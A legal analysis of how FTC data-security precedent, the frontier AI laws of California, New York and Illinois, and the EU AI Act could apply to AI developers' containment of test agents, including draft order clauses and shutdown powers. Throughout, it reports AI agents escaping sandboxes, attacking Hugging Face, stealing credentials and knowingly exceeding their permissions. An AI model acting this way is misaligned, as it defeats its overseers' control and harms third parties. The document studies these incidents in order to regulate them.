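In the 2010s, federal courts had to decide whether a general law much older than the internet covered computer security, a question much like California's. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and misleading business conduct, had no general data-security statute, so it relied on a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" that Congress passed in 1938. One appeals court agreed that weak security could break this ban, but another threw out an FTC order because it was too vague to enforce.

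### Deception and unfairness

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a company deceives consumers if it says or omits something likely to mislead people acting reasonably. The claim or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect their choices. A hotel chain that falsely claims to encrypt card numbers clearly meets this standard. A false claim about how a developer contains its test agents is a harder case, because people may choose a chatbot for other reasons.

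A practice can be unfair even if the company has said nothing false. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The FTC set out this test in 1980, after Congress cut off the agency's funding for several days over its attempt to ban advertising to children. Congress wrote the test into law in 1994.

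In 2005, the FTC began using the ban against companies with weak security. It had brought more than 50 such actions by August 2015, according to *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015), a law firm's note. Most companies settled, so judges rarely had to decide whether the FTC was right.

### Wyndham and the power to call weak security unfair

The hotel company Wyndham did not settle at first. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC said they took the card details of more than 619,000 people, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraud. It alleged that Wyndham let hotels store card numbers in readable text and had no firewalls at critical points in its network. At one hotel, the username and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the software's developer. Wyndham's privacy policy promised encryption and firewalls,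 so the FTC sued for deception as well as unfairness.

Wyndham asked for the unfairness claim to be dismissed. On appeal, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, let the claim go ahead in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). To decide this, the court assumed the FTC's allegations were true. It did not rule on whether Wyndham had acted unfairly.

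Wyndham argued that a business doesn't treat its customers unfairly when criminals attack it. The court replied that a company can be liable for harm it could foresee, even if someone else does the damage. It added that Wyndham could hardly call the second and third attacks unforeseeable. A developer whose agents have already escaped once would have similar difficulty arguing that a second escape was unforeseeable.

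Wyndham also argued that it couldn't have known which security measures the law required, since the FTC had published no rule. The judges thought the statute gave enough notice, because it requires a company to weigh the likely harm to consumers against the cost of better security. They accepted that some cases would be close, but the FTC had accused Wyndham of having no firewall at all in some places. Wyndham settled that December.

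### LabMD and the order that was too vague

LabMD was a cancer-testing laboratory. Its billing manager's computer had LimeWire, a music-sharing program, which exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people to anyone on the program's network. Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file and offered LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and Tiversa later arranged for the FTC to get the file.

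The FTC's administrative judge dismissed the case against LabMD because the agency had not proved substantial injury. The commissioners overruled him in 2016 and ordered the company, which was by then out of business, to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

In 2018 the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia threw out the order. Judge Tjoflat, in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, assumed for the sake of argument that careless security could be unfair. His objection was to the order, and he explained it by imagining an attempt to enforce it:

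1. The FTC tells a court that LabMD has broken the order because its programme lacks some measure, *x*.
2. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need *x*. The FTC's expert, who is equally qualified, disagrees.
3. The order doesn't mention *x*, so the judge has no way to tell which expert has read it correctly. The FTC needs clear and convincing evidence and therefore loses.
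4. If the judge orders LabMD to add *x* anyway, the judge has rewritten the order. The FTC can then come back for *y* and *z*, until the court is running the company's security.

Tjoflat thought a narrow order might have worked, such as one requiring LabMD to prevent staff from installing unauthorised programs. That would have dealt with LimeWire but would not have addressed any other weakness. An order requiring "reasonable" security covers every weakness, but a company can argue indefinitely about what counts as reasonable.

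The *LabMD* decision is compatible with *Wyndham*, which concerned whether the company could foresee a lawsuit. An order needs to be more exact than the law behind it because a company that violates the order faces penalties. Boshell warned in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"* that the ruling called the FTC's existing orders into question. The ruling binds federal courts in only three states, but a company can challenge an FTC administrative order in any circuit where it does business, so a developer based in San Francisco could probably take its case to the court that decided *LabMD*.

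### Why Twitter paid $150 million

Twitter agreed to a twenty-year order in 2011, after two data breaches. The order had the same weak requirement for a "reasonably designed" programme, but it also barred Twitter from misrepresenting how it protected users' private information. Twitter paid no fine, because the FTC generally can't seek one for a first violation of the general ban.

Between 2013 and 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then let advertisers use them to target people. According to the FTC, more than 140 million users provided these details. In 2022 the government alleged that Twitter had broken both the 2011 order and the law, and Twitter paid $150 million to settle.

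The 2011 order made that penalty possible. Without it, the government could have accused Twitter of deception again but generally could not have sought a fine. The case rested on the order's fairly exact ban on misrepresentation, so the government didn't need to prove that Twitter's security programme was unreasonable. The penalty was small, at about a dollar for each affected user.

### What the later order requires

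The 2022 settlement replaced Twitter's old order with a more detailed one. The LabMD order shows what the FTC asked for before it tightened its orders in 2020.

| Clause | LabMD order, 2016 | Twitter order, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | A "reasonably designed" programme | A comprehensive programme, with some named measures, including a written privacy review before any new product that collects private data and limits on staff access |
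| Responsible person | An employee who coordinates the programme | A senior officer certifies compliance every year |
| Outside assessment | Every two years, by a qualified professional whom the company hires | Every two years, by an assessor the FTC has approved |
| Incident reports | Notice to the people affected by the original leak | Reports to the FTC on incidents that affect 250 or more users |
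| Term | Twenty years | Twenty years |

Under the settlement described in the Justice Department's *Twitter Agrees with DOJ and FTC to Pay $150 Million Civil Penalty*, Twitter must certify its compliance every year and report any data privacy incident that affects 250 or more users. The certificate matters because the named executive who has to sign it will probably ask staff hard questions first. Twitter has 30 days from discovering an incident to report it, according to Mondaq's *Twitter will pay 150 million to settle charges*.

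A company that breaks an FTC order can face a civil penalty of up to about $53,000 per violation, as of 2025. Each day of a continuing failure to obey counts as a separate violation. A developer that ignored one clause for a year could owe about $19 million, several times what the same lapse would cost under a California injunction.

An agency may also lose interest in an order that lasts twenty years. In May 2026 X Corp., Twitter's successor, asked the FTC to cancel the order or end it that year. X Corp. argued, among other things, that the order burdens a company whose responsible staff have all left, and that ending it is critical to American leadership in AI, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Seeks Comment on X Corp. Petition to Set Aside or Modify* (2026). Twelve states supported X Corp. and privacy groups opposed it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order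 Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). The petition was still pending in late July. An AI developer under a similar order could make the same argument about American leadership, perhaps with more success.

### Weak assessments and how the FTC tightened them

Outside assessments are meant to show the FTC whether a company is obeying its order, but the older ones were a poor check. The company chose and paid the assessor. Under the LabMD order, the company automatically sent the FTC only the first report and kept later ones in its files unless the agency asked for them.

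The reports also relied heavily on managers' statements about their own controls. Megan Gray, a privacy lawyer, argued in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" Under FTC Orders* (2018) that the reports were not audits in the ordinary sense, because an assessor could largely accept those statements. The accounting firm PwC included a section called "Management's Assertion" in its 2015–2017 report on Twitter.

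PwC assessed Twitter again for the two years to September 2019. Twitter was using phone numbers collected for security for advertising during both periods, and disclosed this itself in October 2019. PwC may have done what the order asked, since an assessor checking security controls might never ask how the advertising department uses the data. But PwC had a similar problem at Facebook, where it judged the privacy controls effective for a period in which Facebook had learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained users' data.

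In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then the FTC's head of consumer protection, announced stricter orders, partly in response to *LabMD*. The new orders name specific safeguards. Assessors must identify the evidence for their conclusions and can't base any finding solely on management's word. They also can't withhold their documents from the FTC by claiming privilege. The FTC can reject an assessor it doesn't trust, but the company still pays the assessor, which creates a conflict of interest that AI auditors also face.

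For containment, a two-year interval between assessments is also much too long. In July an agent escaped within hours of OpenAI restarting its tests. An assessor who arrived a year later could judge that restart only from logs, so an order would have to specify which logs the company must keep.

### A containment order that could survive *LabMD*

An order to keep test agents "reasonably contained" would fail for the reason Tjoflat gave. Two experts could disagree about whether a sandbox was strong enough, and the judge could not use the order to decide between them. An order forbidding any escape would be clear but perhaps impossible to obey, and inability to comply can be a defence against contempt. A workable order would require actions that the company controls and that leave a record.

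It would have to define which tests it covers. One possibility is any run in which a model can execute code while the company has switched off a safeguard that its public products use. Before each of these tests, the company would write a list of every computer the model may use. Two clauses might then read:

> **Network connections.** During a covered test, the company shall not connect any computer on the test list, including one that supplies software to the model, to the internet or to any computer not on the list. The company may send logs one way to a separate system that the model cannot reach.

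> **Stopping and restarting.** If a network log records any other data leaving the computers on the test list, the company shall end the test within 60 minutes of that entry. The company shall not restart the test until its head of security has signed a statement that identifies the route the data took and explains how the company closed it.

The internet connection of OpenAI's package service would have violated the network clause from the first day of testing, whether or not any agent had found a way through it. An inspector could establish this from a map of the network, without having to decide whether the service was secure enough.

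The 60-minute limit comes from OpenAI's own August targets, so the company would find it hard to argue that the limit is impossible to meet. A court could compare two times in a log to decide whether the alleged two-hour delay on 20 September broke the stopping clause. The 60 minutes start at the log entry, not when staff notice it, so poor monitoring would not give the company more time.

These clauses leave gaps. The message board that agents built in May was inside the package service, which would have been on the test list, so the board alone would have broken neither clause. Exact terms also go out of date, and a network rule written in 2026 may make little sense in 2040. The login rule in the Twitter order addresses this by letting the company use a widely adopted alternative if it is equally secure. For containment, requiring the FTC's written approval before any substitution would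 be safer, because experts could again disagree about whether an alternative is "equally secure."

### The 2026 inquiry into AI developers

The FTC has no order of this kind against an AI developer, but it is investigating several. It took early steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, and confirmed the investigation on 30 September. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the investigation covers allegedly unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers.

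On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wants documents on safety incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The marketing materials could support a deception claim.

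Unfairness may be harder to prove than it was against Wyndham, whose customers had fraudulent charges on their cards. The Hugging Face attack mainly harmed another company, and many escapes seem to have harmed nobody. The FTC could argue that such escapes are likely to injure consumers, but its administrative judge rejected a similar argument in *LabMD*, and the appeals court did not decide the question. The FTC would not have to prove injury if it claimed deception instead.

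The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, seems unlikely to let companies blame their AI agents. He compares AI to a tool that does what someone tells it, and has said that companies should answer for the harm it causes. That view makes it simpler to assign responsibility, but it doesn't fit easily with METR's finding that agents often knew they were going beyond what they were allowed to do.

METR is part of the inquiry, though it isn't clear whether the FTC suspects METR of anything or just wants its evidence. If the FTC demanded METR's private report on the July breach, it might learn things that OpenAI kept out of the public version, but developers might then be less willing to let outside investigators in.

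On 26 October an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies received similar demands, but the FTC would not say whether OpenAI's executives were among them. By 4 November the agency had not announced any formal action against either company or any dates for the testimony. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026), a law firm's digest of FTC work, mentions no case against an AI developer in its summary for the week of 9 November.

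## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at companies that train AI models, whereas the FTC has to apply a ban from 1938 to them. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the other two laws start in January 2027, though Illinois delays its main duties for another year. All three require a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how it will assess and limit severe risks. None of them specifies how strong a sandbox must be.

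### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

Before California's SB 53, the major developers published safety frameworks voluntarily, but no law specifically required them to follow those frameworks. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and "comply with" it, according to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company that violates its framework therefore violates the law, and only the attorney general can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

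The law covers anyone who uses more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, including later rounds of training. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Some duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, also apply to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones.

A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its use of outside assessors and its response to critical incidents. The subjects most relevant to containment are the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company.

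The framework must describe the security practices that prevent unauthorised changes to or transfers of model weights by "internal or external parties", which covers a dishonest engineer as well as a foreign hacker. The law doesn't specify whether an agent that copied its own weights would count as an internal party.

The framework must address the risk that a model in internal use gets around the developer's oversight. This is the closest SB 53 comes to a containment duty, but the law doesn't define internal use, and a developer could argue that a model in a sandbox is being tested rather than used. OpenAI could have argued this about the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The law also requires a public report on a model's risks, but only when the developer releases the model.

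All these duties concern catastrophic risk, and the 50-person threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of a few listed things, such as carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evade its developer's control. A test of hacking skill plausibly carries such a risk. But the agent that broke into the Australian Medicare site was looking up spending on skin medicines, and a developer could easily decide that its framework didn't need to cover the sandbox for that kind of work.

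Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that carries out few assessments will have little to send. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

### False statements and the employee who speaks up

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Large developers also can't misstate whether they follow their frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

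A false statement can carry a far larger penalty under SB 53 than under the older consumer law California is using against OpenAI, but a violation of SB 53 is harder to prove. The attorney general would have to show that an assurance about "strict control" concerned catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could respond that its staff honestly and reasonably believed the assurance.

Outsiders may find it hard to check such statements against the published framework, because a developer can redact the framework to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Unlike a journalist or a customer, an attorney general could subpoena that version.

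The law also protects employees who report problems if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates on the company's response, and brief officers and directors each quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

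These rules would do little to protect the hypothetical former employee who posted online that nobody reads the alerts at night. SB 53 protects reports to officials and colleagues but not online posts, and it doesn't expressly cover former staff. A current member of the monitoring team who told the attorney general the same thing would have much better protection, particularly if the company's framework promised that someone would monitor alerts at night.

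### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), it adds a form of registration that requires large developers to name responsible contacts and pay fees that support the state's oversight. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. New York can seek up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

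Illinois' SB 315 has similar registration rules and, like California's law, protects whistleblowers. Its main addition is an annual audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 315 the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. The developer hires the auditor, who may not have a financial interest in the developer. According to Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, a summary and a redacted report must be public within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive them.

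| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 calculations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue | Largely the same | Largely the same |
| Security duties | Publish and follow a framework covering unreleased weights and internal use | Similar framework, plus registration | Similar framework, plus registration |
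| Outside audits | None required | None required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard because developers offer the same models everywhere. A developer will probably write one framework for all three states, so an Illinois auditor's finding that the company broke it would also be good evidence for California's attorney general in a case under SB 53.

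The Illinois audit, however, only checks whether a developer complies with its own framework. If the framework says only that staff respond to alerts promptly, an auditor can confirm that they do without assessing whether the sandbox is effective. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, considers the effect of the audits uncertain, including whether companies that build products on these models will use the published versions.

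### Why a developer can comply by promising little

Suppose two developers each take two hours to stop an agent that has escaped its sandbox. The first developer's framework requires staff to "respond promptly to serious alerts". The second's requires them to respond within 30 minutes and end the run within an hour. The first developer can argue that two hours was prompt, but the second has broken its framework and may owe $1 million.

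Like deception law, SB 53 therefore makes exact promises riskier than vague ones, but it doesn't let a developer stay silent, because the framework must cover all ten subjects. Even a short, general answer might be enough, since the law requires a description of the developer's approach and sets no minimum standard.

A developer can also withdraw a promise it no longer wants to keep, but it must publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. Critics can dispute the justification, but the law does not forbid weakening the framework.

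Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, argues that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises. The group expects enforcement to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text largely supports this. The Office of Emergency Services can review incident reports, but the law gives it no power to inspect developers or demand their test logs. The group also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

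The California State Assembly's July 2025 analysis describes an earlier draft of the state's law that required annual outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The final law left the audits out. Later amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments for models used internally, so only the Office of Emergency Services sees summaries of those assessments.

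A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for OpenAI. As under the older consumer law, the total depends on what counts as one violation. Unless the number of violations is high, the threat of a public lawsuit probably matters more than the money.

### Evidence for later rules

SB 53's defenders say it was meant as a first step. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, critics of that bill objected to new liability for harm caused by AI, a requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, and identity checks on cloud customers. SB 53 lets companies fill in the details as they learn what works.

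The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, *Trust but Verify*, states this view best. Ziosi and colleagues write that a legislature that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, but one that waits leaves people exposed to serious harm. A law that makes companies disclose their practices produces evidence that legislators can use to write better rules later. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about modest frameworks. If one developer commits to stopping an escaped agent within an hour and another commits to nothing, a legislature can compare the two and consider making the one-hour limit compulsory.

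The events of 2026 only partly support the argument. California proposed tougher rules within a year, but the proposals followed incidents that the public knew about mainly from OpenAI, its victims and METR. SB 53's reporting duty probably didn't cover the best-known of these incidents, and the state's first anonymised summary of the reports it receives isn't due until January 2027. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs enough information about serious incidents and stronger outside assessment.

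Several contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another writer, works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. *Trust but Verify* discloses these moves and says they came after the work was done. The job changes don't make its argument wrong, but they show how few people specialise in this law and how easily those specialists move between writing about it, administering it and working for the companies it covers.

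### Auditors before a duty to hire them

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

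Neither law appears to require a developer to hire an auditor. They address the earlier problem of whether qualified auditors exist and whether any consultant can claim the title, since a duty to hire an auditor would achieve little without a supply of qualified ones. A public registry would also give a company's customers or insurers a list of auditors to choose from if they wanted to insist on an audit themselves.

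Nine days after signing the two auditor laws, Newsom issued an executive order that told state agencies to fast-track them and asked for recommendations on stronger ones. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that the order also revived the idea of a "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed in 2024. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the options under study included placing outside verifiers inside developers. The governor can tell agencies to open the auditor registry sooner, but only the legislature can require developers to use the auditors listed on it.

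### What the governor's panel recommended

The result was *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page report that Newsom released on 18 November, two days after the state sued OpenAI. The press usually attributes it to a panel of four experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. But according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report from the Anadolu news agency, the state's Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts.

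| | California law in late 2026 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards | Each developer writes its own | The state sets a baseline for all |
| Outside assessment | Not required | Required during training, development and deployment |
| Auditors | A registry and a framework for verification | Licences that the state can revoke |
| Who picks the auditor | The developer | The state should consider assigning one |
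| Whistleblowers | Staff who deal with critical risks | Contractors and former employees as well |
| Emergency shutdown | No state power | Developers demonstrate that they can do it, and the state can order it |

The state baseline would remove much of the advantage of a vague framework, since a developer would have to meet the standard whether or not it had promised anything. It would also apply during training, so it would cover a research prototype like the one in July. But if the standard is itself vague, requiring only "appropriate" isolation, enforcers will have the same trouble the FTC had with "reasonable" security in *LabMD*.

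Licensed organisations would turn the standards into test procedures, get sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. No regulator had a right to see what OpenAI cut from METR's report.

The panel was more cautious about who should choose the auditor. It said only that the state should "consider" assigning auditors itself, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. At a state Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that the developers will keep working with them. Under a licensing system, the state can punish an auditor who gives in to that pressure, if it finds out, but assigning auditors would remove much of the reason to give in. The practical objection to assignment is that state officials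 would have to know which of a handful of organisations can test a particular sandbox, and that some of the best might not want the work on the state's terms.

The panel also recommends a surcharge on auditors' fees to help pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service. This would make audits more expensive, though the extra cost is unlikely to matter to a developer with $500 million in revenue. Another recommendation is to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

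### Shutdown drills and the emergency power

Large developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. In July, OpenAI overlooked a second version of the research model it had shut down, and California alleges that in September it took about two hours to stop an escaped agent. A drill timed by an inspector might have exposed both weaknesses if it had covered internal test systems as well as public products.

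The state could also order a shutdown itself. According to UA.News, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards and update its guidance.

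A mistaken order could cut off hospitals or businesses that rely on a model before a judge has heard from the company. The requirement to use the least restrictive measure reduces this risk, because stopping one test run harms nobody outside the developer. A bigger limitation is that a shutdown order reaches only computers the developer controls, so it cannot stop the use of weights that someone has already copied.

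The power would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its agents until a week after it was over, so the state could hardly have acted sooner. Jefferson Public Radio also describes the power as meant for companies that refuse to contain their systems, but OpenAI shut down its tests once it understood what was happening. A security standard with regular inspections would have been more likely to prevent the attack, because the package service was connected to the internet long before the agents attacked anyone.

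The panel also proposed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The state would have reserve authority to cap this work, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to it.

### Responses and the new legislature

Anthropic welcomed the report's approach to independent evaluation. Cuéllar, now the company's chief global affairs officer, gave its response and promised further work with California's leaders, but he did not endorse licences or the shutdown power. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that critics considered that law's requirements a possible burden on innovation. Opponents may object similarly to the new proposals, which go much further.

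Safety groups were mostly enthusiastic about the report. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "excellent", and the auditing nonprofit AVERI urged Newsom to act on it through a special session of the legislature or his existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). But AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, objects that the panel did not recommend an immediate cap on automated AI research, arguing that by the time the danger is obvious it may be too late to impose one.

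Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom said in late November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days. This is unlikely because of the legislative calendar. All pending bills died when the old legislature's session ended on 30 November. The new legislature meets for about two hours on 7 December and then breaks until 4 January 2027, the day Xavier Becerra succeeds Newsom as governor. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature interviewed in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), expects lawmakers to take up AI after that.

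Two proposals are public so far. McNerney wants to set safety standards and require safety evaluations, and state senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). On 1 December Newsom said he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare for laws he expects to pass within months. Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority, but he has not committed to the panel's exact terms.

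Congress could also block new California requirements. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a House bill that, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting duties. SB 53 itself doesn't apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

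## The European Union's AI Act and its security duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets officials test a developer's models, which none of the three state laws does. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, examine models and impose fines. It has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing.

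### Duties for the most powerful models

The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the legal text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, this means a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could cause widespread harm, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but can argue that its model is an exception.

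Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyberattacks among these risks. Developers must also give the model and its physical infrastructure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity protection. Publishing a framework and following it might be enough under SB 53, but it isn't enough to meet this duty. However, "adequate" is no more exact than the "reasonable" security requirement that led to the FTC's loss in *LabMD*.

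These duties have applied since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains what adequate protection involves. Its safety and security chapter asks each developer to set a security goal that names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. The Code doesn't expressly list foreign intelligence services, which are probably the most capable of stealing model weights, so each developer has to decide whether to expect them.

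The Code lists fairly specific protections for unreleased weights. The developer should keep a register of every place it stores them, encrypt them, limit which people and programs can reach them, and get an alert if someone copies them to a device it doesn't manage. The developer can substitute other measures that achieve the same purpose. A complete register might have helped OpenAI find the second version of its research model sooner.

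The measures against insiders include background checks, staff training and checks for tampering with training data. Unlike SB 53, they also clearly cover the model itself, since the Code asks developers to use sandboxes to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights out of the company. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, says in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wants to know how companies stop humans or AI from stealing a model.

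However, an agent can escape a sandbox even if its weights stay inside. The agents that attacked Hugging Face copied the company's code and stole credentials, but they aren't known to have taken their own weights. Their escape fits better under the Code's commitments on loss of control, which are much less specific about technical measures.

The Code's rules on outside assessment have a similar gap. Developers must generally have independent evaluators test a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. For security, the Code calls for outside reviews mainly where the developer doesn't have enough expertise of its own. A developer with a large security team could therefore follow the Code without letting an outsider examine its sandboxes.

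The Code also requires developers to assign responsibility for risks within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities they must assign: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. Developers must describe the arrangement in their safety frameworks and give the people responsible enough money, staff and information. These requirements are relevant to OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let its test run, but a framework could assign all four roles and still not specify whether the engineer on call may stop a test.

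### Signing the Code or complying another way

Signing is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission takes the signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must use other adequate means to show that it meets them. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a developer compare its measures with the Code's, and warns that the developer may receive more requests for information.

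Breaking the Code is not an offence in itself, so the Commission would still have to show that the company had broken the Act. But a signatory that had not met its commitments under the Code would find it awkward to argue that its security was adequate.

### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission has five main powers, which it can use in roughly this order:

1. **Request information.** The Commission can ask for documents and other evidence of compliance. A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine.
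2. **Evaluate the model.** If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts.
3. **Require measures.** It can ask the developer to comply with its duties or, if an evaluation raises serious concern, to reduce the risk.
4. **Restrict the model.** It can ask the developer to limit the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
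5. **Impose a fine.** PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives the maximum as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million (3 per cent), which is hundreds of times SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The fixed maximum of €15 million applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €200 million, for example, 3 per cent is only €6 million, so the maximum would be €15 million.

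The European Commission can act faster in an emergency. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine.

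The same regulation gives evaluators much better access than METR had at OpenAI. The Commission can demand the weights, the source code and access to the computers that host the model, including every level of access the developer's employees have. It can require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing. When it chooses outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with a developer in the previous 12 months, which might count against METR.

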